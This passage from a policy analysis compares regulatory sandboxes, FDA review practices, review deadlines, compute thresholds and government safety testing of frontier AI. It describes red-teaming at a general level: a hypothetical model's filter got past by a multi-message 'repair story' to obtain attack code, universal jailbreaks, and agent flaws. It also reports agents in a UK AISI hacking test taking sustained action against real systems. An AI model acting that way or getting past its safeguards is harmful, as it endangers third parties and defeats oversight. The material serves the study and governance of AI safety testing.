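More investment and start-ups are good for innovation, but neither measures safety, because a dangerous product can also attract investors. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability.

Five years later, there was still little evidence. Allen, an American law professor and long-standing critic of sandboxes, reviewed their first decade and found that the independent studies mostly measured funding and patents. Those measures show that joining a sandbox benefits the firm, but not whether customers are better off or regulators have become better at their jobs.

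The closest study concerns Canada, where securities regulators used sandboxes to oversee platforms for trading cryptocurrencies. In *Sandbox Fictions*, Sarro (2025) found that the regulators kept using these special arrangements long after the platforms had supposedly left the sandboxes. According to Allen's account of the findings, regulators rarely anticipated new dangers. They tended to act when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after consumers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction.

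This study covers how officials behaved, not how much customers lost. It is still worrying for AI, because the main argument for review is that experts will notice dangers nobody has seen before, and close contact evidently didn't give the Canadian regulators that ability. AI testers may do better because they spend their time attacking the model, while a financial regulator mostly watches how a firm treats its customers.

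Utah's legal services sandbox lets companies try out services that the usual rules on lawyers would forbid, and requires them to report complaints. By the end of June 2022, customers had made 11 complaints, about one for every 2,123 services, according to Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022). Six concerned possible harm, or about one for every 3,892 services.

These rates are low, but a person who gets bad legal advice may not find out for years, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary Utah lawyers. A low complaint rate would also be weak evidence that Heron is safe. Someone who used the repair story to get attack code would have no reason to complain, and the water plant's customers would not know which model had helped the attacker.

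The trials are also expensive. Allen cites a 2019 report by a UN-backed working group and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which interviewed regulators that had set up sandboxes. Almost two-thirds had significantly underestimated the staff and money they would need. The report also concluded that most of the regulatory questions firms raised could be settled without a live test, often by an advisory office. For AI, this supports having experts examine a model and talk to its developer as part of review much more than it supports relaxing rules in exchange.

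### The riskwashing criticism

A sandbox could even make customers less careful. In *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, Brown and Piroska criticize the British scheme as "riskwashing", a term based on greenwashing. A regulator does this when it makes a product seem less risky through measures that only superficially resemble a serious effort to assess and reduce the risk.

They give three reasons. A trial with a few chosen customers can't show how the product will affect the financial system once millions of people use it. The firm and regulator talk in private, so it is easy to be selective about what outsiders hear. And the case officers help design the test and its safeguards, so they are judging something they helped make.

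Some evidence supports part of this. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose soon after firms entered, and that small, young firms benefited most. They think investors treat admission as a sign of quality. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, has a very different starting point from Brown and Piroska, but its paper *The Sandbox Paradox* also warns that sandboxes could leave consumers unsure which products are reliable and which the government is propping up.

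But nobody has shown that this sign of safety is false. Brown and Piroska relied on published documents and secondary sources, because the FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. They found no product that passed through the sandbox and then proved more dangerous than the public believed. Having an adviser check every piece of automated advice also protected the customers in that trial. The criticism is much stronger for risks to the whole financial system, which a six-month test with a capped number of customers could not measure.

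People could easily misunderstand AI testing in the same way. If officials tested Heron only for biological weapons, Northgate could truthfully announce that the government had tested it, and customers would probably assume the tests also covered cyberattacks. Publishing a short list of what officials did and did not examine would largely prevent this, with little risk to security.

### Assessing the company as well as the product

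Medical-device regulators have long decided whether products are safe enough to sell. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot called Pre-Cert to test a different way of reviewing software. The FDA's usual process was built for physical devices that change slowly, but a company may update a medical app every few weeks.

Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would first assess the company, including how it tested its products, protected patients' safety and handled cybersecurity. A company that did well would get a shorter review of each product, or none for low-risk products. In exchange, it would give the FDA data on how its software performed in real use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the start-up Pear Therapeutics.

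The pilot ended in September 2022 without leading to a permanent programme. The FDA concluded that the approach was impractical under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation. Under American law, the FDA must judge whether a particular device is reasonably safe and effective, and it can't rely on a good opinion of the manufacturer instead. The agency had tried to work within the law by using its "De Novo" process for new types of device with low or moderate risk. But when it accepts a device this way, it creates a category that competitors can use for similar products, including competitors whose practices it has never assessed.

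Pre-Cert therefore provides little evidence about whether assessing companies makes products safer. It does show that goodwill on both sides can't make up for missing legal powers. Nine companies had volunteered and the FDA was enthusiastic, but after five years the agency still had no lawful way to give a trusted company the lighter review it intended.

The idea has some appeal for AI. Officials who examined how Northgate tests its models might notice that its staff try only requests that fit in a single message. Fixing that habit would have exposed the repair story and would improve the testing of every later model. Officials who examined only Heron might find one flaw and leave the habit in place.

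### Advice before filing, and approval of later changes

Two other FDA practices have lasted. One is the Q-Submission programme, which lets a device maker ask the agency questions before applying for permission to sell. The company might ask whether a planned clinical study has enough patients, or which existing device to use as a comparison. The FDA normally aims to give written feedback within about 70 days, and the company can also request a meeting or ask further questions later.

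This closely resembles iterative review. The big difference is that the company will eventually need the FDA's permission, which gives it a strong reason to ask hard questions early and take the answers seriously. Feedback from CAISI or UK AISI does not lead to such a decision, so the FDA's experience is better evidence for compulsory review with early advice than for advice alone. The FDA's unusually close work with the drug company Biogen also later drew heavy criticism, which suggests that early advice can threaten a regulator's independence.

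The second practice deals with updates. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. After approval, it can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application.

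A plan for Heron might let Northgate update its filter at any time, provided the updated filter stopped the repair story, the reworded version and every other attack on an agreed list. A new model trained with ten times as much computation would fall outside the plan and go back to the testers. Officials would use their judgement once, when they approved the plan, and later updates would follow a fixed rule written for that product.

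Agreeing in advance which changes need permission may be the most useful idea that AI regulators could borrow from medical device regulation, because it saves officials from reviewing every small change. But it works only if somebody can predict what a change might do. A company that retrains software to read scans from a new type of X-ray machine knows roughly what could go wrong. A frontier model given more training may gain an ability its developer did not plan for, and the agreed list of attacks would not test for it.

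### Sandboxes for AI itself

In 2024, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, launched the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. It chose five products for a pilot that December and seven more for a second phase in October 2025. The products are still subject to medical device law, and taking part does not count as approval.

The pilot concentrated on problems that existing device rules handle badly, including how to detect when a language model invents facts in a medical document, how to explain a system's output to doctors, and how to notice if a system gets worse after hospitals start using it. The MHRA mostly learns from this which evidence to demand from companies. That is valuable when there are no settled methods, but it does not show that patients came to less harm.

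The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, or to share one with other members. In a sandbox, a company agrees a plan with the national authority, tests its system under supervision and then receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, though it still has to compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop a test that creates a serious risk nobody can reduce.

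Spain started its AI sandbox early and selected 12 AI systems for a pilot in 2025. These sandboxes mainly suit companies that build products for uses such as recruitment or medicine, while the EU's AI Office oversees frontier models.

Dividing supervised trials between countries has gone badly in finance. In 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test one product in several countries, but each firm had to satisfy the entry requirements of every country it chose. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test. Allen notes that the network has not run a second round. A frontier model usually goes on sale in dozens of countries at once, so its developer would have good reason to want one thorough review that several governments accept.

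### What carries over to frontier models

Live trials work best when problems show up quickly among ordinary users. Suppose one user in 100,000 would think of using Heron to attack a water plant. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. Expert testers can look for the attack deliberately, so the range of attacks they try matters more than the number of users. A frontier developer could still use a limited release to find common faults, as long as nobody treats a trial without incidents as evidence against rare misuse.

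| | Finance and medical devices | Frontier models | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | The FCA accepted 118 firms in five cohorts | A handful of developers | Officials can give each developer close attention, but there are too few cases for studies like those of the FCA's sandbox |
| Size of a trial | A capped amount of business for about six months | Private testing, or early access for selected partners | Limits on users help to find common faults. They do little about rare misuse, and one bad user may be enough to cause a disaster |
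| Reversibility | Firms can refund money and manufacturers can recall devices, although some injuries are permanent | A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights | The idea of a plan for closing early carries over to models that stay under the developer's control |
| A measurable outcome | Losses, complaints and injuries, though the main sandbox studies measured funding and start-ups | No agreed measure of safety, and the worst harms may never have happened before | Officials could count serious flaws found before release, how many the developer fixed, and how many outsiders found later |

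## How quickly each approach decides and adapts

The FCA gives firms six months to test a product, and the FDA takes about 70 days to answer a device maker's early questions. Frontier developers work on shorter schedules. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6, so a review of Opus 4.6 on either timetable could still have been running when the next model was ready.

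Iterative review tends to decide more slowly than fixed rules but adapt more quickly. A fast decision has little value if officials base it on a requirement that no longer fits the technology.

### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

Much of the argument over Executive Order 14409 was about the length of the review window. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days with each covered model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The order President Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days.

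None of these figures is a deadline for a verdict. The public may also wait longer than 30 days. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release usually comes after the trusted partners have had access.

Whether 30 days is long depends on how often companies have something new for review. The table uses Anthropic's dated announcements from 2026. The first two dates come from *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview. The June date comes from Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, and a later post by Willison puts the last release on or just before 10 November.

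| Announcement | Date in 2026 | Days since the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | about 10 November | about 154 |

Anthropic released other Claude models between these dates, so the real gaps were shorter. Even without counting those releases, a 90-day review would last one and a half times as long as the gap between the first two announcements, and the company would regularly have had two models under review at once. A 30-day review would take up about half of that gap, and a 14-day review less than a quarter.

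A shorter review window also leaves less time for repeated testing and fixes. Northgate's testers found the repair story in their second week and finished retesting on day 27. With 14 days, they might have found the flaw but could not have consulted the specialist or checked the new filter. With 90 days, they could have gone through the cycle three times.

Officials can act much faster than this in an emergency. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the federal government barred foreigners from using the model that same month. Willison records that Anthropic announced a suspension on 12 June, but by then the model had been out for three days.

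Fixed rules of the Californian kind add almost no waiting time, since no official has to read the developer's report before release.

### How many teams a 30-day review needs

A company waits for 30 days only if a team is free when its model arrives. Suppose a testing centre has to review 30 models a year, or six from each of five companies. This is roughly the pace of the first two gaps in the table. By a standard result in queueing theory called Little's law,

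average number of reviews in progress = models arriving per day × days per review

which here is 30/365 × 30, or about 2.5.

A team that handles one review at a time can finish about 12 a year. Two teams would finish 24 and fall six models further behind every year. Three teams could finish 36, but models don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each review starts immediately, more than three reviews will be under way nearly a quarter of the time. The last column of the table shows how many teams the centre would need to cover every review under way on at least 95% of days.

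| Length of each review | Average number in progress | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.2 | 3 |
| 30 days | 2.5 | 5 |
| 90 days | 7.4 | 12 |

If rivals time their launches to respond to one another, the peaks in review work will be higher and the centre will need still more teams. Some of those teams would be idle for much of the year, and a finance ministry may not want to pay for them. A centre with too few teams has to make companies wait or shorten its reviews, and under a voluntary scheme it can only shorten its reviews.

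Belfield expected a regulator to handle only 5 to 20 reviews a year, because each company would train a frontier model once or twice annually. Judging by Anthropic's calendar, that seems too low if every notable release counts, but it may be about right if officials count only newly trained models and treat the rest as updates. If 10 of the 30 models are new and take 30 days each to review, while the other 20 are updates that take a week each, the average number of reviews in progress falls from 2.5 to 1.2. The FDA's approach to planned changes would therefore roughly halve a testing centre's work, provided someone can tell minor updates from major ones.

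### What deadlines do to reviewers

A deadline protects companies from slow officials, but it may also make the officials careless. The best-known evidence comes from drug approvals. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications by a set date. The target is six months for priority drugs and ten months for ordinary ones, down from an initial year.

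*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA began to approve many drugs in the last weeks before its review deadlines. The paper compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio, as first published | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The drug was withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
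| The drug received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 is large. If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would have been. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is based on few cases and the interval is very wide.

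FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn acknowledged errors and published a correction, but stood by their main finding. The original figures are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Carpenter and a new group of co-authors (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that approvals made then were linked with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that analysis too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA letter.

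Late approvals could be linked with safety problems even if nobody had rushed. Reviewers take longer over a drug with worrying trial results, so it tends to be approved late, and it is also more likely to cause safety problems afterwards. The clustering of approvals near deadlines shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions, but not whether they made the decisions worse.

An FDA reviewer who has doubts on the last day can refuse to approve the drug, but if American AI testers have doubts on day 30, the developer may release the model anyway. A deadline is therefore likely to leave some tests undone. One remedy is to pause the clock when testers report a serious flaw and restart it when the developer delivers a fix. Northgate would then have a reason to repair its filter quickly, and testers who found the flaw on day 29 would still have time to retest. Companies would want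 a written definition of "serious", because otherwise officials could turn 30 days into 90 whenever they liked.

### How a compute threshold ages

A delay in updating requirements is harder to notice than a delay in reaching a decision, because nobody is waiting in a queue for the update. The compute threshold is the clearest example.

Legislators and officials settled on both of the familiar training-compute thresholds in 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 was meant to cover the most capable models of the day, while the 10^26 in the American executive order was above every known model and would apply to the next generation. California and New York later adopted the higher figure.

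On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some models that had advanced the frontier; some were trained with far fewer operations.

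According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), California's threshold includes fine-tuning, and McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's total includes training after the first stage, so the figure doesn't depend on a convenient way of counting. Anthropic has not said which models were above the threshold.

Hardly anyone outside the company seems to have expected this. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude needed. Anthropic itself had told a writer in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to the writer's note, which Willison (2025) posted. A threshold may be easy for a developer to check, but developers usually keep their training figures secret, so a regulator who relied on public estimates would have been wrong about which models the law covered.

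The threshold missed these models because training methods improved. If the computation developers need to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls to a tenth after 1/log₁₀(g) years.

| If the computation needed each year falls to | Time until it falls to a tenth |
|---|---|
| A half | 3.3 years |
| A third | 2.1 years |
| A sixth | 1.3 years |

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving. The table shows roughly how long it would take for the lower threshold to become as out of date as 10^26 is now. At the fastest of the three rates, it would take 16 months.

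Legislatures can take longer than that. New York's lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later. Only California's Legislature can change that state's threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament and member states can block. This should be quicker than passing a new law, and the Commission can meanwhile designate individual models below the threshold.

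Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is meant to cover. Belfield's threshold would rise, because the largest training runs keep growing and a fixed number would eventually cover models well behind the frontier. That suits a law meant to cover only the most capable models of the day. Anthropic wants its threshold to fall, which suits a law meant to cover any model that can help with a cyberattack, because the amount of computation needed for that ability is falling. Legislators who pick a single number without saying which purpose it serves will not know how to revise it.

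### Attaching the duty to the developer

Another response is to base the law's coverage on the company instead of the model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Duties would apply to a company because of its overall characteristics and activities, with a trigger such as its total spending on AI research and development. The law would then also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as security and how the company uses AI internally.

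Suppose Northgate releases five models in a year. One of them, Heron, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The other four took 6 × 10^25 each, but thanks to better methods, one of those four, Egret, is as good at hacking as Heron. Northgate spends $2 billion a year on AI research. The last column covers the case where Northgate never trained Heron.

| What triggers the duty to report on a model | Models covered | Models covered without Heron |
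|---|---|---|
| The model itself used more than 10^26 operations | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| The model itself used more than 10^25 operations | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Its developer has trained any model with more than 10^26 operations | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Its developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

Under the first trigger, Northgate could release Egret without a report, even though Egret is as dangerous as Heron. The third trigger stops working as soon as a company no longer needs a big training run, even though it looks like a rule about developers.

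California's SB 53 mixes the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and must then publish its framework. It must publish a transparency report only for new models that also exceed that threshold, so a company could remain covered by the law but release many later models without a report. McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold had also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside the rules.

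A spending trigger should go out of date more slowly. Better methods reduce the computation a model needs, but leading companies have tended to spend the savings on more research. The trigger is also easier to verify, since accountants already audit company spending. It is weakest against a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying methods that larger companies discovered. It also identifies only the companies whose models deserve attention, so if Northgate released 40 models a year, most of them harmless, someone would still have to decide which ones to test properly.

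This last decision suits review better than rules. Officials who already know Northgate could ask which of its models had gained new abilities and review only those. An entity-based law therefore works well with iterative review, because the law identifies the companies, a group that changes slowly, while officials choose among their constantly changing models.

### Measuring what the model has learned

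In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over N tokens is

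L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 0.70, the model gives the right token a probability of about 50%, taking a geometric average.

Loss has a big advantage over a count of operations because if a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, the count falls but the loss stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reproduces a comment by a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who for this reason considered loss a step in the right direction compared with compute.

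Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes this proposal and objects that a naive comparison between companies would be misleading because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's.

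Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −Σ ln pᵢ is 910 for both. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 910/1,300 = 0.70, while the other uses 30% more tokens and scores 0.54. The second appears to be far past the limit, although it predicts the passage no better than the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular distortion, since the text is the same for both models.

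The text is harder to agree on. OpenAI measured its models on a small sample from its own code, which no other company can use. A common limit would need a passage that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret. As with the NSA's classified benchmark, a company could not then check its own model before asking.

The more serious drawback is that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index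 of general ability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. A law that relied on loss alone would have missed most of that progress.

Since then the opposite has happened. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one. Some of this may be an artefact of the small sample, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. But a legislature that set a limit in 2025, expecting to have nearly a year to revise it, could have had much less time.

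Loss still seems useful as one of several triggers. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, requires a way to tell when a new model is significantly more capable than the last. A loss below a set level could prompt a full examination, as long as a higher loss did not exempt a model from one.

### Changing the tests overnight

Supporters of review can say that all these problems come from writing a number into law. If testers learn that people can get past a safeguard by spreading a request over several messages, they can start checking every model for this weakness the next day, without a vote or public consultation. The American voluntary framework took only about two months from President Trump's signature to the White House's announcement that it was ready.

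Officials can also quickly withdraw requirements that they introduced quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months. A company may plan a training run a year ahead, but if officials can change the system at will, it cannot know what they will expect by the time the model is finished. Northgate might design Heron's safeguards to meet the standard that testers applied to its last model, then learn in the final week that the testers want something stricter.

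This objection applies much more to changes in the standard than to changes in the tests. A school can fairly set new exam questions every year because it publishes the syllabus in advance. Similarly, an AI regulator might announce that a model must not give practical help with attacks on infrastructure, state how often a safeguard may fail, and promise six months' notice before tightening that limit. Testers could still invent new attacks every day and keep them secret. Northgate would have no right to know about the repair story beforehand, but it would know how reliably its filter had to stop such attacks.

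The notice period would slow adaptation when the standard was wrong. If officials discovered that a permitted failure rate of 4% was far too high for a new kind of attack, they would have to wait six months to lower it or use an emergency power. Companies would want to know what counts as an emergency, but officials could not list every qualifying danger in advance.

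## How thoroughly each approach can check a model

Even if an agency can change its tests overnight, its chances of finding a model's dangers depend heavily on what the testers have to work with.

| What testers need | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Testers who see only the developer's results can check its reasoning, but they can't try an attack that nobody at the company thought of |
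| A version without safeguards | It shows how much harm the model could do if someone got past the safeguards |
| Time | Northgate's testers did not find the repair story until their second week |
| A computing budget | A model may fail a hard task only because the testers stopped it early |
| The developer's documents | Testers who know how a safeguard works can aim at its weak points |
| Retests after fixes | Northgate's first filter mostly stopped the repair story but often let a reworded version through |
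| Freedom to publish | Outsiders can't judge a test if they never see the results |

Iterative review can, in principle, supply all of this. A law like California's gives outsiders some of the developer's documents, and once the model is on sale, they have the same access to it as any other customer.

### What government testers found in 2025

The fullest public accounts of government testing come from AI companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their voluntary work with CAISI and UK AISI over roughly the previous year.

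In July 2025, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's specialists used early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two new flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

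At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Testers working through a checklist might have recorded the flaws as harmless and moved on. The team attacked a version that was already public, so a review that ended on release day might also have missed the flaws.

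UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, it tested the safeguards that are supposed to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. The institute had:

- prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' requests.

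The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change how it engineered the product, enforced its policies and trained its filters.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account. Because OpenAI had switched off these bans for the testers, some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for a criminal to find. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the product was.

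The third case involved both governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's "constitutional classifiers", filters designed to detect attempts to get dangerous help from a model. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. They had access to models with no protection, full protection and various levels in between, as well as the filters' scores and Anthropic's records of known weaknesses. The teams spoke daily at critical stages, but Anthropic does not give the total time spent on testing.

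The officials found several kinds of weakness, including "universal jailbreaks", which can get past safeguards for many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched some weaknesses one at a time, but one discovery led it to redesign the safeguards to deal with a whole class of attack. Such a redesign can be necessary because a developer that fixes only the wording the testers used will keep failing retests, as Northgate's first filter shows.

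These accounts are good evidence that experts with deep access find real flaws and developers fix at least some of them. Officials have endorsed the accounts in general terms. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". But the companies chose what to describe, and neither account lists the flaws that remain.

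No one knows how many flaws the testers missed, but comparing the results of two separate teams gives a rough estimate. Suppose one team testing Heron finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a third of all the flaws. That would make 30 in total, of which the two teams together found 18. The true number is probably higher, because easy flaws are more likely to be on both lists.

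The US and UK governments already test some of the same models. They could make this estimate if their teams worked separately for part of the time and then compared their findings. Anthropic's account does not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's.

### Testing in 2026

American officials have tested more models since then but told the public less. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the testing centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models' capabilities. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how good the tests are.

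Britain's institute has published more, but its access has become less secure. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would let the institute test the company's newest models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The parliamentary inquiry *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the lack of a legal power to demand access as one of the gaps in British law.

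Officials can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If officials find a dangerous ability in a closed model this spring, a downloadable model could therefore have it by the autumn, without the safeguards that officials helped to improve.

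Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In August UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that the institute was resuming most of its testing after tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and redesigning some of them. A test that seals the model off completely is safer, but it shows less about what the model would do in the real world.

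Private evaluators sometimes work under much tighter limits than UK AISI did in 2025. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR had ten business days of access to the model and its reasoning, and ran a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. Even accurate scores from a developer may reveal nothing about a danger that the benchmarks don't measure.

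### How the computing budget changes the result

A tester also has to decide when to stop. Most tests limit how many tokens an AI agent may use on a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) studies what happens when testers raise that limit. It treats a model's ability as a curve that relates its score to its token budget. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

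On the institute's set of short hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed 50 million. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. On public tests of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

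A low token limit affects long tasks most, because an agent needs thousands of tokens for something a skilled person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and sometimes billions for a week's. It therefore stops agents from finishing the hardest tasks, which may be the ones officials most want to know about.

UK AISI also measured each model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled human would need for the hacking tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If low-budget tests suggested that the horizon doubled every five months, a 60% steeper trend would mean it doubled about every three months.

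The token budget for a test can determine whether a fixed rule applies to a model. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a hacking horizon above eight hours but did not specify the budget. A developer that used 2.5 million tokens per task would measure two hours and conclude that the law did not apply. With 50 million, an equally honest test of the same model would measure 14 hours. Writing the budget into the law would solve the problem for a while, but newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so the right figure keeps changing.

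Reviewers can raise the budget whenever a score is still climbing, as long as they can pay for it. UK AISI's comparison drew on 78 hacking exercises. If testers gave a model ten attempts at each, at an invented price of $5 per million tokens, the most they could spend would be:

| Limit per attempt | Tokens for 780 attempts | Cost for one model | Cost for 30 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.95 billion | $9,750 | $292,500 |
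| 50 million | 39 billion | $195,000 | $5.85 million |

That covers only one type of test for one type of danger. An agency without a large computing budget would have to run fewer tests or stop them sooner, and either would make the models it reviews look safer than they are.

More computation does not always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget. UK AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. An agency could save money by finding out which of its tests allow this. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result for each kind of test.

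### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Some dangers are hard to find by questioning a model. For example, whether AI is speeding up the development of its successors depends on what happens across a whole company, and much of the evidence is in internal records. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at such records.

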